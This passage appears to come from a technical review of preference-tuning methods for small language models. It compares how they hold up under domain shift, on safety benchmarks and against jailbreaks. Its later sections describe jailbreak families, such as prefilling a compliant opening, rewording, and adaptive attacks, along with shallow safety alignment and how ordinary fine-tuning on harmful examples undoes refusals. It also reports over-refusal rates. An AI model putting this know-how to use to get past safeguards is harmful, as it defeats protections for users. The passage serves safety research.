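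Training takes about as much compute as DPO. With four GPUs, an epoch on the 8-billion-parameter model took 0.90 hours instead of 3.61, because each GPU handled a quarter of the data. One GPU could train the four sets of matrices in turn in about 3.6 hours, using no more memory than DPO with LoRA.

The method still needs extra compute after training, because a developer can't merge the combined policies into one ordinary set of weights and every token needs a pass through each policy. Barla and colleagues mostly applied the minimum token by token, which took about 1.25 hours to answer and judge AlpacaEval's 805 prompts on one A100. Sampling exactly from the formula took about 80 hours, because the policies rarely agreed on a whole answer. Even the faster version is a poor choice for a model meant to run on a phone.

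### TPO and three kinds of shift

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, prepare DPO for changes in who asks, how they word their prompts, and what they prefer. The training code gives more weight to the groups of examples with the highest loss, and shifts the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that hurts the policy most. For changed preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of each label could be wrong. If $m$ is the winner's lead in implied reward, the loss on a pair becomes

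$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\max(m,0).$$

Ordinary DPO's loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Jian and Yang's loss, with $\rho=0.01$, is lowest at a lead of 4.6, where the implied preference is 99%. This curbs overconfidence, but they keep the answer pairs fixed, so in the counterexample their loss would determine the ratio of answer 1's probability to answer 2's and constrain answer 3 no more than ordinary DPO does.

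The paper proves that the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to one over the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving this bound takes 16 times as much data from that group. The proof covers a simplified policy with fixed features and assumes that the data varies enough in every direction those features can take.

TPO has the most extensive tests on very small models. On short emotional texts, it raised average accuracy under four kinds of shift from 82.6% to 85.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 87.6% to 88.7% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Accuracy measures how often the model ranks the preferred answer in a given pair first, so these tests can't detect whether the policy has started to write responses unlike either answer.

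Training the 1-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with this method took about 15 minutes longer than with DPO on two H100s, or about half a GPU-hour more. Shifting the prompts took most of the extra time. The reference model must also process the shifted prompts, so the developer can't compute its probabilities beforehand. Tuning may take more compute than the method itself, because the published search ranges for five settings allow 640 combinations.

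### Which repairs fit on one GPU

With LoRA, a single GPU is enough to train a model of a few billion parameters with any of the four repairs, so the choice between them depends on what each one protects against and how the finished model will run.

| Repair | Covers unseen answers | Smallest model tested | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on new answers | yes, if the policy samples them | 2B | generation and a reward model |
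| DPO-PRO | no | 3.8B | labels with probabilities |
| PEPO | yes, if the policies disagree | 7B | several passes per generated token |
| TPO | no | 0.5B | about 15 minutes on two H100s at 1B, plus tuning |

DPO on new answers is the only repair that has been tested on models below 3 billion parameters and can also reach answers outside the original pairs, so it is the sensible one to try first if a suitable reward model is available. Before trying any of the repairs, a developer can run SFT on the dataset's preferred answers, remove pairs that would train the wrong behavior, and compare answers from several checkpoints. In the SafeRLHF experiment, running SFT and removing such pairs closed most of the safety gap between DPO and PPO.

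## Tests on new domains and new kinds of harm

Preference data rarely covers everything that users will ask. A developer may have ratings of Reddit summaries when users want news summaries, or safety labels for one kind of crime when users ask about another. Two recent studies of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters test how well SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO perform under such changes, and one also tests GRPO. Neither includes constitutional training.

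In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using either SFT or PPO. They tested the models on Reddit posts and news articles, with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO beat SFT on both, but both methods did worse on news by about the same amount. In a separate test on general instructions, PPO's performance fell less than SFT's on the hardest requests, which asked for several steps at once.

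### From Reddit posts to news articles

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) extended this comparison to six methods and two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The University of Sheffield researchers trained the base versions with LoRA. For summarisation, they used about 92,000 human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-5-nano compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and the scores below are the share of comparisons that Llama won.

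| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06% | 51.10% | 29.96 |
| ORPO | 60.96% | 35.30% | 25.66 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO score within 1.6 points of each other on news, although Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps between Reddit and news scores that offline methods specialise too narrowly in their training domain and that GRPO prevents this. DPO's gap is 47 points larger than PPO's, and 46 of those points come from DPO's higher score on Reddit. These scores don't justify using GRPO or PPO, which need a reward model and rollouts, for news summaries alone, and DPO is the better choice for a developer who needs both kinds of summary.

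The gap can be misleading because it shrinks when a model forgets what it learned, as well as when it generalises. PPO started from an SFT model that won 59.57% of comparisons on Reddit and ended at 44.30%, about the same as Llama before any training. The researchers attribute this partly to PPO's instability, which made the model forget what it had learned about Reddit.

The gap also depends on how hard each test is, because a win rate is measured against human summaries, which differ between the two domains. The untrained Llama had no training domain to specialise in, but its gap was already 29 points, only 3 points smaller than DPO's. DPO improved on the untrained model by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so nearly all of the improvement carried over.

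KTO and ORPO did worse on news. KTO won 51.10% of comparisons, and ORPO won 35.30%, slightly less than SFT alone. Another ORPO run won 47.60%, and the two runs seem to differ in whether a separate SFT stage came first. Without SFT, the other offline methods did worse on news, with DPO at only 38.29% and KTO at 41.00%. GRPO and PPO always started from an SFT model, and DPO nearly tied with them on news only when it did too.

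On OLMo, the gaps are reversed. Models trained by DPO on Reddit data alone had gaps of about 1 point, compared with 8.3 for GRPO and 6.5 for PPO. These small gaps don't show that DPO generalised better, because one of the DPO models won 41.1% of comparisons on Reddit, no more than the untrained OLMo's 41.8%, and so had hardly any improvement to lose. GRPO and PPO reached 42.8% and 41.7% on news, only slightly above the untrained model's 39.1%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest a general explanation, that offline training keeps reinforcing the same fixed examples while online training uses new outputs as the policy changes. This fits Llama much better than OLMo.

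### News summaries without preference labels

A developer often has ordinary text from the new domain but no preference data for it. Karouzos and colleagues mixed human-written news summaries into the SFT data and took all the preference pairs from Reddit. On Llama, this raised the news score after SFT from 36.07% to 57.31%. From there, DPO raised it to 68.50%, GRPO to 60.74% and PPO to 58.10%. On OLMo, the same method gave 66.90% with DPO and about 55.9% with GRPO. On both models, DPO scored higher than GRPO in both domains, although its gap between domains was larger.

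Mixing the data seems safer than training on one domain after the other. SFT on news and then on Reddit gave Llama a news score of 56.40%, but the reverse order gave 35.22%, no better than SFT on Reddit alone. The researchers suggest that late training on news erased summarising skills the model had learned from Reddit. This explanation seems doubtful, because SFT on news alone reached 54.90% without any training on Reddit. The study reports only one score per setting, so the effect of order may not recur.

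### From engineering to cooking questions

For the second test, the models learned from answers on AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, and then answered questions from AskCulinary, a forum about cooking. The change of topic made little difference to most scores. The untrained Llama scored 7 points higher on the cooking questions.

Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the judge was missing a flaw in the answers. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on engineering answers explained mainly how they stop the bird from sticking and the fat from smoking. The answer was sensible but included little about gravy. So the researchers tried another judge prompt, which asked for a professional culinary manner and discouraged engineering jargon. The score of the DPO model trained on engineering answers fell from 61.45% to 57.62%, which they take as a sign that it was answering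 like an engineer.

The paper's own results suggest another explanation. The score of a model trained by SFT on cooking answers alone, with none from the engineering forum, fell almost as much, from 64.94% to 61.45%. The new prompt may favour polished writing over the way people write on Reddit. That would also explain why models trained on a larger model's answers gained from the change.

Differences of 3 or 4 points are close to the smallest this judge can detect. On 60 answers per forum, its choices matched individual annotators' choices 62 to 80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69 to 77% of the time.

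### From cybercrime to violence

The safety test used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of risky requests with two answers each. Training covered only cybercrime, and the new domain was violence and physical harm. OpenAI's moderation service checked the trained models' answers, and the safety score is the share it did not flag.

Most methods taught the models too little refusal in the training domain to test whether it transfers. After GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs, Llama scored 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence, compared with 38.4% and 32.9% before any training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from similar SFT results that refusing cybercrime requests doesn't carry over to violence, but these models had learned very little refusal that could carry over.

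The labels may be part of the problem, because they record which of two answers is safer even when both are harmful. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers made DPO safer in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

KTO did best among the methods trained on these labels. Applied directly to the untrained OLMo, it scored 74.52% on cybercrime and 76.49% on violence, while DPO scored 55.20% and 58.12%. The researchers suggest that KTO benefits from separate "good" and "bad" labels. However, KTO's results depended heavily on the starting point. On Llama, it scored 70.5% on violence without SFT and 35.5% after SFT on cybercrime answers. SFT had helped KTO in summarisation, so developers can't assume that its effect on one task will carry over to another.

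### A larger model's answers as the winners

The highest scores came from pairs that a larger model helped to create. The teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three answers to each prompt in the new domain. Each answer became the preferred response in a pair, and the response already in the dataset became the rejected one. For news, the rejected response was the human-written summary. Karouzos and colleagues call this pseudo-labelling. They used the preferred responses for SFT and the pairs for preference training, and repeated the summarisation runs with a tenth of the data.

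| Llama trained on the teacher's news summaries | Reddit | News | News, a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 95.70% | 83.37% | 83.68% |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.79% | 78.50% | 77.08% |
| KTO | 95.37% | 83.01% | 84.38% |
| ORPO | 96.80% | 82.38% | 82.58% |

The smaller dataset saves a lot of compute because the teacher, which writes the summaries, has nearly nine times as many parameters as the student. If each summary is 100 tokens long, writing three for each of the 287,000 news articles takes about 120 GPU-hours by the operation counts in the worked example. A tenth of the articles would take about 12 GPU-hours, and slow generation would raise both figures.

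Preference training added almost nothing here. SFT on the teacher's summaries did about as well as KTO and ORPO, and 5 points better than DPO. It also needs the least computation of the four. A developer with access to a good teacher could reasonably stop after SFT.

These win rates probably overstate the improvement in quality. The judge compares the student's summaries with human-written ones, and human-written summaries were the rejected option in every training pair. In a sample of 200 pairs, the judge preferred the teacher's summary 96.5% of the time. A student can therefore win most comparisons by copying the teacher's style.

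To separate the effect of the new domain from that of the teacher's writing quality, the researchers also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts. SFT on those summaries scored only 44.15% on news. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from training in the right domain, but the Reddit scores don't fit that conclusion. On Reddit, SFT on the teacher's Reddit summaries won 72.41% of comparisons, while SFT on its news summaries won 95.70%. The larger number of news articles can't explain the gap, since SFT on a tenth of them still won 92.75%. Perhaps the teacher writes fuller summaries of long articles, and the judge scores fuller summaries higher in either domain.

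For the safety test, the teacher's prompt included instructions to decline harmful requests and offer safe alternatives. Every method except PPO brought Llama above 95% on violence and above 99% on cybercrime. The cybercrime scores are better evidence of generalisation, because both stages of training used only prompts about violence. However, the test has no harmless requests, so it can't detect excessive refusals.

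Like constitutional training, this method replaces human labellers with a model. But a judge that follows a constitution can pick either of two answers, whereas the Sheffield study always marks the teacher's answer as preferred. The most similar method is the DPO stage of Maiya and colleagues, though their teacher also had a constitution in its prompt. The Sheffield results are therefore evidence about copying a larger model, and don't show whether a small model can apply principles to unfamiliar topics.

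### DPO reversed a safety gain on OLMo

SFT on the teacher's answers brought OLMo to 99.78% on cybercrime and 95.64% on violence. DPO then trained the model on pairs in which the teacher's answers were still the preferred ones, and the scores fell to 74.52% and 63.14%. KTO and ORPO did not cause such a drop on OLMo, nor did DPO on Llama.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrast between preferred and rejected responses can overwrite what the model learned during SFT. This is plausible because DPO can shift probability to text outside its preference pairs. ORPO's SFT term works against this effect.

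The difference from KTO may have a simpler explanation. DPO's learning rate was 0.00001 and KTO's was 0.0000008, about a twelfth as high, so KTO may just have changed the model less. Running DPO at the lower rate would help distinguish between the two explanations. Until then, a developer should test the SFT model before starting DPO and keep a copy of it. If DPO lowers the safety score, the SFT model is the better one to release.

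### Loss of variety

Training on the teacher's summaries also made the models repetitive. To measure this, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same article, converted each into a vector that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average similarity from 1. A higher number means more variety. These are the results for Llama on news:

| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | GRPO | PPO |
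|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, human-written | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| News, teacher-written | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The researchers argue that online reinforcement learning preserves variety because the policy learns from its own rollouts. Only the second row fits this explanation. With Reddit data, PPO had the least variety, and Kirk and colleagues also found less variety with PPO than with SFT. With the teacher's data, GRPO and PPO started from an SFT model that scored 0.07, so they restored some of the variety that SFT had removed.

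A reader who wants one summary won't mind that 16 attempts would be alike, but sameness across different articles is easier to notice. A stock pattern that opens with "The article discusses" appeared in about 10% of the summaries from the DPO model trained on the teacher's data, compared with 10.5% of the teacher's own summaries and about 0.2% of those by human writers. The student had learned the pattern from the teacher, and the judge did not penalise it. A developer could remove such phrases from the teacher's output before training.

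When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty in PPO, both the quality and the variety of the summaries fell, even though the penalty keeps the model closer to the SFT model, whose outputs are more varied.

### DPO and PPO led on safety in LLaMA-7B

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found much better safety results for PPO. They started with the original LLaMA-7B after SFT on general instructions, then trained it with each method on about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. Llama-3.1-70B judged the answers. The figures below show the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, so lower is better.

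| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails (new) | DataAdvisor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

DPO did best on BeaverTails and PPO did best on DataAdvisor, and both did much better than KTO and ORPO. ORPO was only slightly worse than PPO on requests like those in its training data, but it gave harmful answers to half of the DataAdvisor requests.

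The gap is as hard to interpret here as it was for summaries. The SFT model had no training on the safety data, yet its rate of harmful answers was 40 points higher on BeaverTails than on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74 points higher on DataAdvisor, so the new requests must be harder for it to refuse. A better measure is the share of the SFT model's harmful answers that each method eliminated. DPO eliminated 89% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 78% on BeaverTails and 97% on DataAdvisor, while PPO eliminated 65%, 69% and 99.6%. KTO's share fell from 74% on PKU-SafeRLHF to 46% on BeaverTails and 59% on DataAdvisor, and ORPO's fell from 57% to 33% and 45%. This measure gives the same ranking on new data but doesn't depend on the difficulty of the requests.

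Janiak and colleagues attribute ORPO's weakness to the SFT term in its loss. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, because its only SFT model wasn't trained on the safety data. Training a model by SFT on the safe answers would test whether imitation alone generalises so poorly.

The reward model reduced harmful answers more when it was used for training than when it was used for filtering. To test filtering, the researchers had the SFT model write 16 answers to each request and used PPO's reward model to pick the best. At the higher of their two sampling temperatures, which makes the answers more varied, this reduced harmful answers on DataAdvisor from 91.3% to 73.9%, while PPO reduced them to 2.0%. Filtering also requires the model to generate 16 answers for each one it returns, so it is a poor substitute for PPO on a small device.

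At the lower temperature, the trained models wrongly refused no more than about 3% of ordinary requests, so they weren't safe simply because they refused everything. However, the test didn't focus on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Training had larger side effects on style and accuracy. On AlpacaEval, the judge rated PPO's answers at least as concise as the reference in 58% of cases, compared with 32% for DPO. It rated PPO's answers at least as factual as the reference in 59% of cases, compared with 63% for DPO and 66% for KTO.

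The safety figures are the most trustworthy of these, because the judge agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of labels for harmful answers, compared with 77.6% for factuality and 63.2% for conciseness. But those checks used answers from other models. The conference version, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on Qwen2 and reports consistent trade-offs between the methods.

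### Why the studies disagree about PPO and KTO

PPO was one of the two safest methods in the Polish study, but it had almost no effect on safety in the Sheffield one. OLMo scored 36.6% and 36.8% on cybercrime in two of its PPO runs, compared with 35.9% before any training. On violence it scored 49.5% and 48.6%, compared with 48.2%. The policy had barely changed, which suggests a problem with the training set-up more than a weakness of PPO.

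The two studies set up their safety training very differently:

| | Karouzos and colleagues | Janiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | untrained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B | LLaMA-7B after general SFT |
| Safety pairs | cybercrime only, ranked by relative safety | one safe and one unsafe answer in each |
| Measure of safety | a moderation service checks each answer | a 70-billion-parameter model compares it with a reference |
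| Learning rate, DPO | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Learning rate, PPO | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate, KTO | 0.0000008 | 0.000001 |

The Sheffield team set DPO's learning rate at ten times PPO's, and the Polish team did the reverse. The same rate can have different effects with LoRA and with full training, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. But PPO's low rate could help explain why it did so little in the Sheffield study, and DPO's high rate could help explain why it undid OLMo's safety training. The Polish team also tuned PPO's KL penalty after seeing that false refusals rose steeply when the policy moved too far. Neither study searched for the best settings for every method, so neither ranking establishes which method is safest.

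The data probably favoured the Polish models as well. Each of their safety pairs contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, which gives a reward model or a DPO loss a clear signal. A pair ranked only by relative safety may teach the model to prefer a mildly harmful answer to a very harmful one. The Polish team also trained on more than one kind of crime, so its new test sets may contain many kinds of harm the models saw in training. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that safety data truly outside the training distribution is hard to find.

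KTO ranked first in the Sheffield study and third in the Polish one, but its rates of unsafe answers were not far apart. In the Sheffield study's best case, KTO left about 24% of OLMo's answers to violent requests unsafe. In the Polish study, which used a different measure, it left 31% and 37% of answers unsafe on the new sets. The rankings differ mainly because the other methods did so badly in the Sheffield study, while DPO and PPO did well in the Polish one.

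Before choosing between these methods for safety, a developer should look for training pairs with one clearly safe answer, cover as many kinds of harm as possible, and try more than one learning rate. It also helps to keep one category of harm out of training and use it for testing. All the requests in these two studies came from fixed lists, so the studies don't show how any of the models would respond to an optimised attack.

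## Tests against adversarial prompts

A model that refuses every request on a fixed list may still answer one of them after an attacker tries a hundred wordings. Researchers have attacked safety-trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in this way, and their results leave little doubt that ordinary safety training is weak against such attacks. There is much less evidence on whether PPO, DPO or constitutional training resists them best, because most of the studies introduce a new method and include the older ones only as baselines.

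### Counting successful attacks

Some jailbreak tests reuse prompts that people have written and shared. Others search automatically for text that defeats refusals, reword the request persuasively, or control how the answer begins. A fixed attack makes the same changes to a request however the model responds, while an adaptive attack uses the model's answers to choose the next attempt. Results from fixed attacks are easier to compare across models, but a developer can train a model to resist those wordings without making it safer against new ones.

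When a test makes $N$ attempts on each harmful request, its results can be reported as an any-attempt rate or a mean rate. The any-attempt rate, which corresponds to the rate under attack defined earlier, is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. It can only rise as $N$ grows. The mean rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and it can be far lower. If each attempt independently has a 1.4% chance of success, a hundred attempts per request will succeed at least once on 76% of requests, and halving the chance to 0.7% only reduces that to about half. The mean rate suits a service that blocks users after a few suspicious requests. The any-attempt rate is closer to the real risk for a model on a laptop, where nobody limits the number of attempts.

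Neither rate means much without the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training R1-Llama to refuse directly lowered its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a fixed set of requests, from 54.0% to 0.6%. But the trained model also refused half of the harmless questions in XSTest, which are worded to sound dangerous. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) found a similar trade-off in four models. Fewer attacks succeeded after SFT than after DPO, but the models trained with SFT refused 13.6 to 66.8% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6 to 10.8% for those trained with DPO.

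### Safety training that is only a few tokens deep

A single weakness may explain why several families of attack work. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening. If an attack gets the model past those tokens without a refusal, safety training does little to stop it from giving a harmful answer.

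The SFT loss helps explain this. Its gradient with respect to the score of the correct token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 1%, $1-p$ is 0.99. Once the refusal has begun, even a model without this training can usually finish it. It may give each remaining token a probability of 95%, so $1-p$ is only 0.05.

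DPO multiplies the gradient of each whole answer by a single number, which doesn't change the balance between early and late tokens. The rejected answer has the same imbalance, because a harmful answer also becomes predictable once it has started. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a proof for both losses. For DPO, the late tokens' contribution to the gradient is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ at every training step, where $\epsilon$ is an error term that the proof assumes stays small.

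PPO and GRPO have the same weakness for a different reason. They train on the policy's own rollouts, and a policy that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes the first half of a harmful answer, so it is rarely trained to stop halfway. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow safety training to the structure of next-token training, in which early tokens influence every later prediction. But that would apply equally to training on mathematics, so it can't be the whole reason.

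This concentration in the first few tokens also appears in very small models. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with the same model instructed to refuse. On 500 answers to harmful prompts, the two models' predictions differed most in the first 10 tokens, and the difference faded after about 30.

Researchers disagree about whether a model stops recognising harm after a compliant opening. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat at the end of each request. Its accuracy in separating harmful from safe requests was over 98% at that point, but fell almost to chance after a forced compliant opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the harm signal grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, but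 is clear only at special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

These findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues trained their classifier at one position and applied it at others, so it may have failed only because the model represents harm differently at those positions. If so, a developer has to teach the model to act on the harm it already recognises, which should be easier than teaching it to recognise harm again.

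Later work has extended the effect of training beyond the opening of the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training schedule suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO, so standard DPO does have some effect deeper in the answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before committing to an answer, which spreads the effect of training over the assessment. The decision then becomes a critical point, because overwriting it could make replies either safer or less safe.

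Shallow training is also easy to undo by further training. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the first tokens. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 88.9% with ordinary SFT, but only to 4.6% with the constrained loss. This protects a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, but an attacker who can download a model's weights would use the ordinary loss instead. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for robust defences but not sufficient.

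### GRPO for safety on Qwen3 models

In safety training, groups of answers with identical scores, which give GRPO nothing to learn from, do the most damage on the requests where the policy behaves worst. If it gives a safe answer with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

With eight answers, this is 99% when $p$ is one half but only 8% when $p$ is 1%. Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups in plain GRPO contained no safe answer.

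They also found that unsafe answers became more varied during training. Their version of GRPO includes a bonus for variety, and when a whole group is unsafe, only this bonus and the KL penalty act on the policy. When the two have equal weights, as in their runs, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the square root of its reference probability. Two unsafe answers with reference probabilities of 90% and 10% then move to 75% and 25%, which is more varied but no safer. A developer can avoid this problem by leaving out the bonus, as the GRPO loss in the worked example does, but the policy would still learn nothing from groups without a safe answer.

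The proposed remedy, Beacon, adds an SFT loss on a safe example answer to each harmful request, so the model can still learn when all its rollouts are unsafe. It also discards the quarter of rollouts with the least contrast in reward, rewards usefulness on harmless prompts, and adds a KL penalty on those prompts to discourage needless refusals.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on fixed prompts. The first three columns of figures measure harmful answers and the last measures refusals of harmless questions, so lower is better in all of them. ThinkSafe uses SFT to train the model on its own answers, including refusals it wrote when instructed to refuse.

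| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 31.9% | 2.9% | 34.9% | 2.0% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 2.2% | 30.1% | 2.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 23.2% | 1.9% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

GRPO did only slightly better than DPO, and SFT on self-written answers did far better than either. Most of Beacon's advantage may therefore come from its SFT term. The ablation adds the components one at a time, which should show whether this is so, but it contains an inconsistency. One partial version has an average error of 2.36% and an XSTest refusal rate of 14.4%. If the average covers the same four tests as in the main results, that refusal rate alone would make the average at least 3.6%.

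Chen and colleagues tested Beacon with 300 harmful requests from HarmBench and four automated attacks. The average attack success rate was 1.33% against Beacon, compared with 6.58% against ThinkSafe and 11.75% against plain GRPO. The model and its size are not given in the description of this test or in the figure caption. Qwen3-8B is a reasonable guess because several of the paper's other analyses use it, but the result can't count as evidence about a 0.6- or 1.5-billion-parameter model. The experiments across five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, used fixed prompts, on which Beacon reduced the average error by 15.6 to 30.4 percentage points.

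The 1.33% is also an average over attacks. It is 16 successes in 1,200 combinations of request and attack, so at least one of the four attacks could have succeeded on as many as 5.3% of the requests. For plain GRPO, which had 141 successes, that share is between 12% and 47%.

Training took 4,500 steps, and the model generated 72 answers per step, or 324,000 in total, each up to 8,192 tokens long. Chen and colleagues used LoRA on four A100s for models of up to 8 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Generating that many answers is a lot for a developer with one GPU, especially when SFT on the same kind of safe answers already gives most of the improvement on fixed prompts.

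### On-policy self-distillation under four kinds of attack

Fu and colleagues trained a model to behave as if it always had a safety instruction in its prompt. The policy writes an answer without the instruction. A frozen copy of the starting model then reads the same answer with the instruction $c$ in view, and training moves the policy's prediction for every token towards the copy's. In simplified form, the loss is

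$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

For harmless prompts, a separate instruction tells the copy to help. The method, OPSA, needs no reward or value model, so it uses the same amount of memory for weights as DPO. By the counts in the worked example, each answer takes $10NT$ operations: $2NT$ to generate, $2NT$ for the frozen copy and $6NT$ to train. Every token carries a training signal, so OPSA avoids the problem GRPO has when every answer in a group is unsafe.

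The attack test covered 159 harmful requests and five reasoning models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, plus R1-Llama and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The baselines were the starting models and ThinkSafe, and did not include DPO, PPO or GRPO. Each cell below gives the mean rate followed by the any-attempt rate, averaged over the five models.

| Attack | Starting models | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
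|---|---|---|---|
| Wordings written by people | 47.2% / 100% | 14.5% / 97.6% | 15.1% / 90.7% |
| Control of the answer's opening | 36.3% / 52.6% | 6.4% / 12.1% | 1.3% / 2.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 16.4% / 54.7% | 6.0% / 31.9% | 5.3% / 26.5% |
| Repeated rewording based on the model's answers | 42.8% / 55.8% | 21.8% / 32.8% | 22.0% / 32.5% |

OPSA is clearly better than ThinkSafe only when the attacker controls the opening of the response, which fits the finding that corrections from OPSA's teacher concentrate on the first tokens. Fu and colleagues call all four attacks adaptive, but only one adjusts to the model's answers as it runs. The two methods perform equally against that attack on average, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this attack remains a limitation.

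The results for the shared wordings show that a low mean rate can be misleading. For Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe's mean rate was 1.4%, but for 90.6% of the requests, at least one wording worked. With OPSA, the mean rate was 0.7%, and at least one wording worked for 61.6% of the requests.

Smaller models were easier to jailbreak. Against the responsive attack, OPSA's any-attempt rate was 15.7% for Qwen3-8B, 25.2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 45.9% for the smallest. ThinkSafe did somewhat better on the smallest model, at 39.0%, but with only 159 requests, the 7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

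Some of this safety comes from refusing more prompts, including harmless ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA stopped every attack on the opening but also refused 20.8% of the harmless prompts in WildBenign, a set drawn from ordinary requests, while ThinkSafe refused 7.6%. On the other four models, OPSA refused fewer of these harmless prompts than ThinkSafe.

The wording of the instruction strongly affects how often the trained model gives harmful answers. Fu and colleagues measured how often each candidate instruction turned an unsafe answer from the starting model into a safe one. For Qwen3-0.6B, this "flip rate" was 11% with a mild instruction and 77.5% with a strict one. After training on a small dataset, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench was 73% with the mild instruction and 5% with the strict one. Their figures also show the average refusal rate on WildBenign rising from 0.3% to 23.5%,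 although they report no corresponding rise in needless refusals. A developer can measure flip rates without any training, and would benefit from measuring refusals of harmless prompts at the same time.

The ThinkSafe baseline also casts doubt on Beacon's lead in the attack test, part of which may come from the baseline being weak. Chen and colleagues trained ThinkSafe with LoRA, while Fu and colleagues trained all the weights. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe's harmful rate on HarmBench was 9.1% with LoRA and 0.8% with full training, while Beacon's was 4.0%. The starting model scored about 35% in both papers, so the tests seem comparable. On R1-Llama, however, Beacon did better than the fully trained ThinkSafe on two of the three harmful sets. Llama Guard, the classifier that graded the fixed-prompt tests in both papers, had also filtered ThinkSafe's training data, which could make ThinkSafe look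 better than it is.

### DPO and PPO as other methods' baselines

Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to teach models to stop partway through a harmful answer. They started rollouts from adversarial prompts or partly written harmful answers, and penalised every further token at which the model's internal state resembled a harmful request. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with the average over eight attacks.

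| Training | Average of eight attacks | Control of the opening |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.3% | 25.6% |
| DPO on the Egida safety data | 42.9% | 14.7% |
| Causal GRPO | 5.8% | 0.0% |

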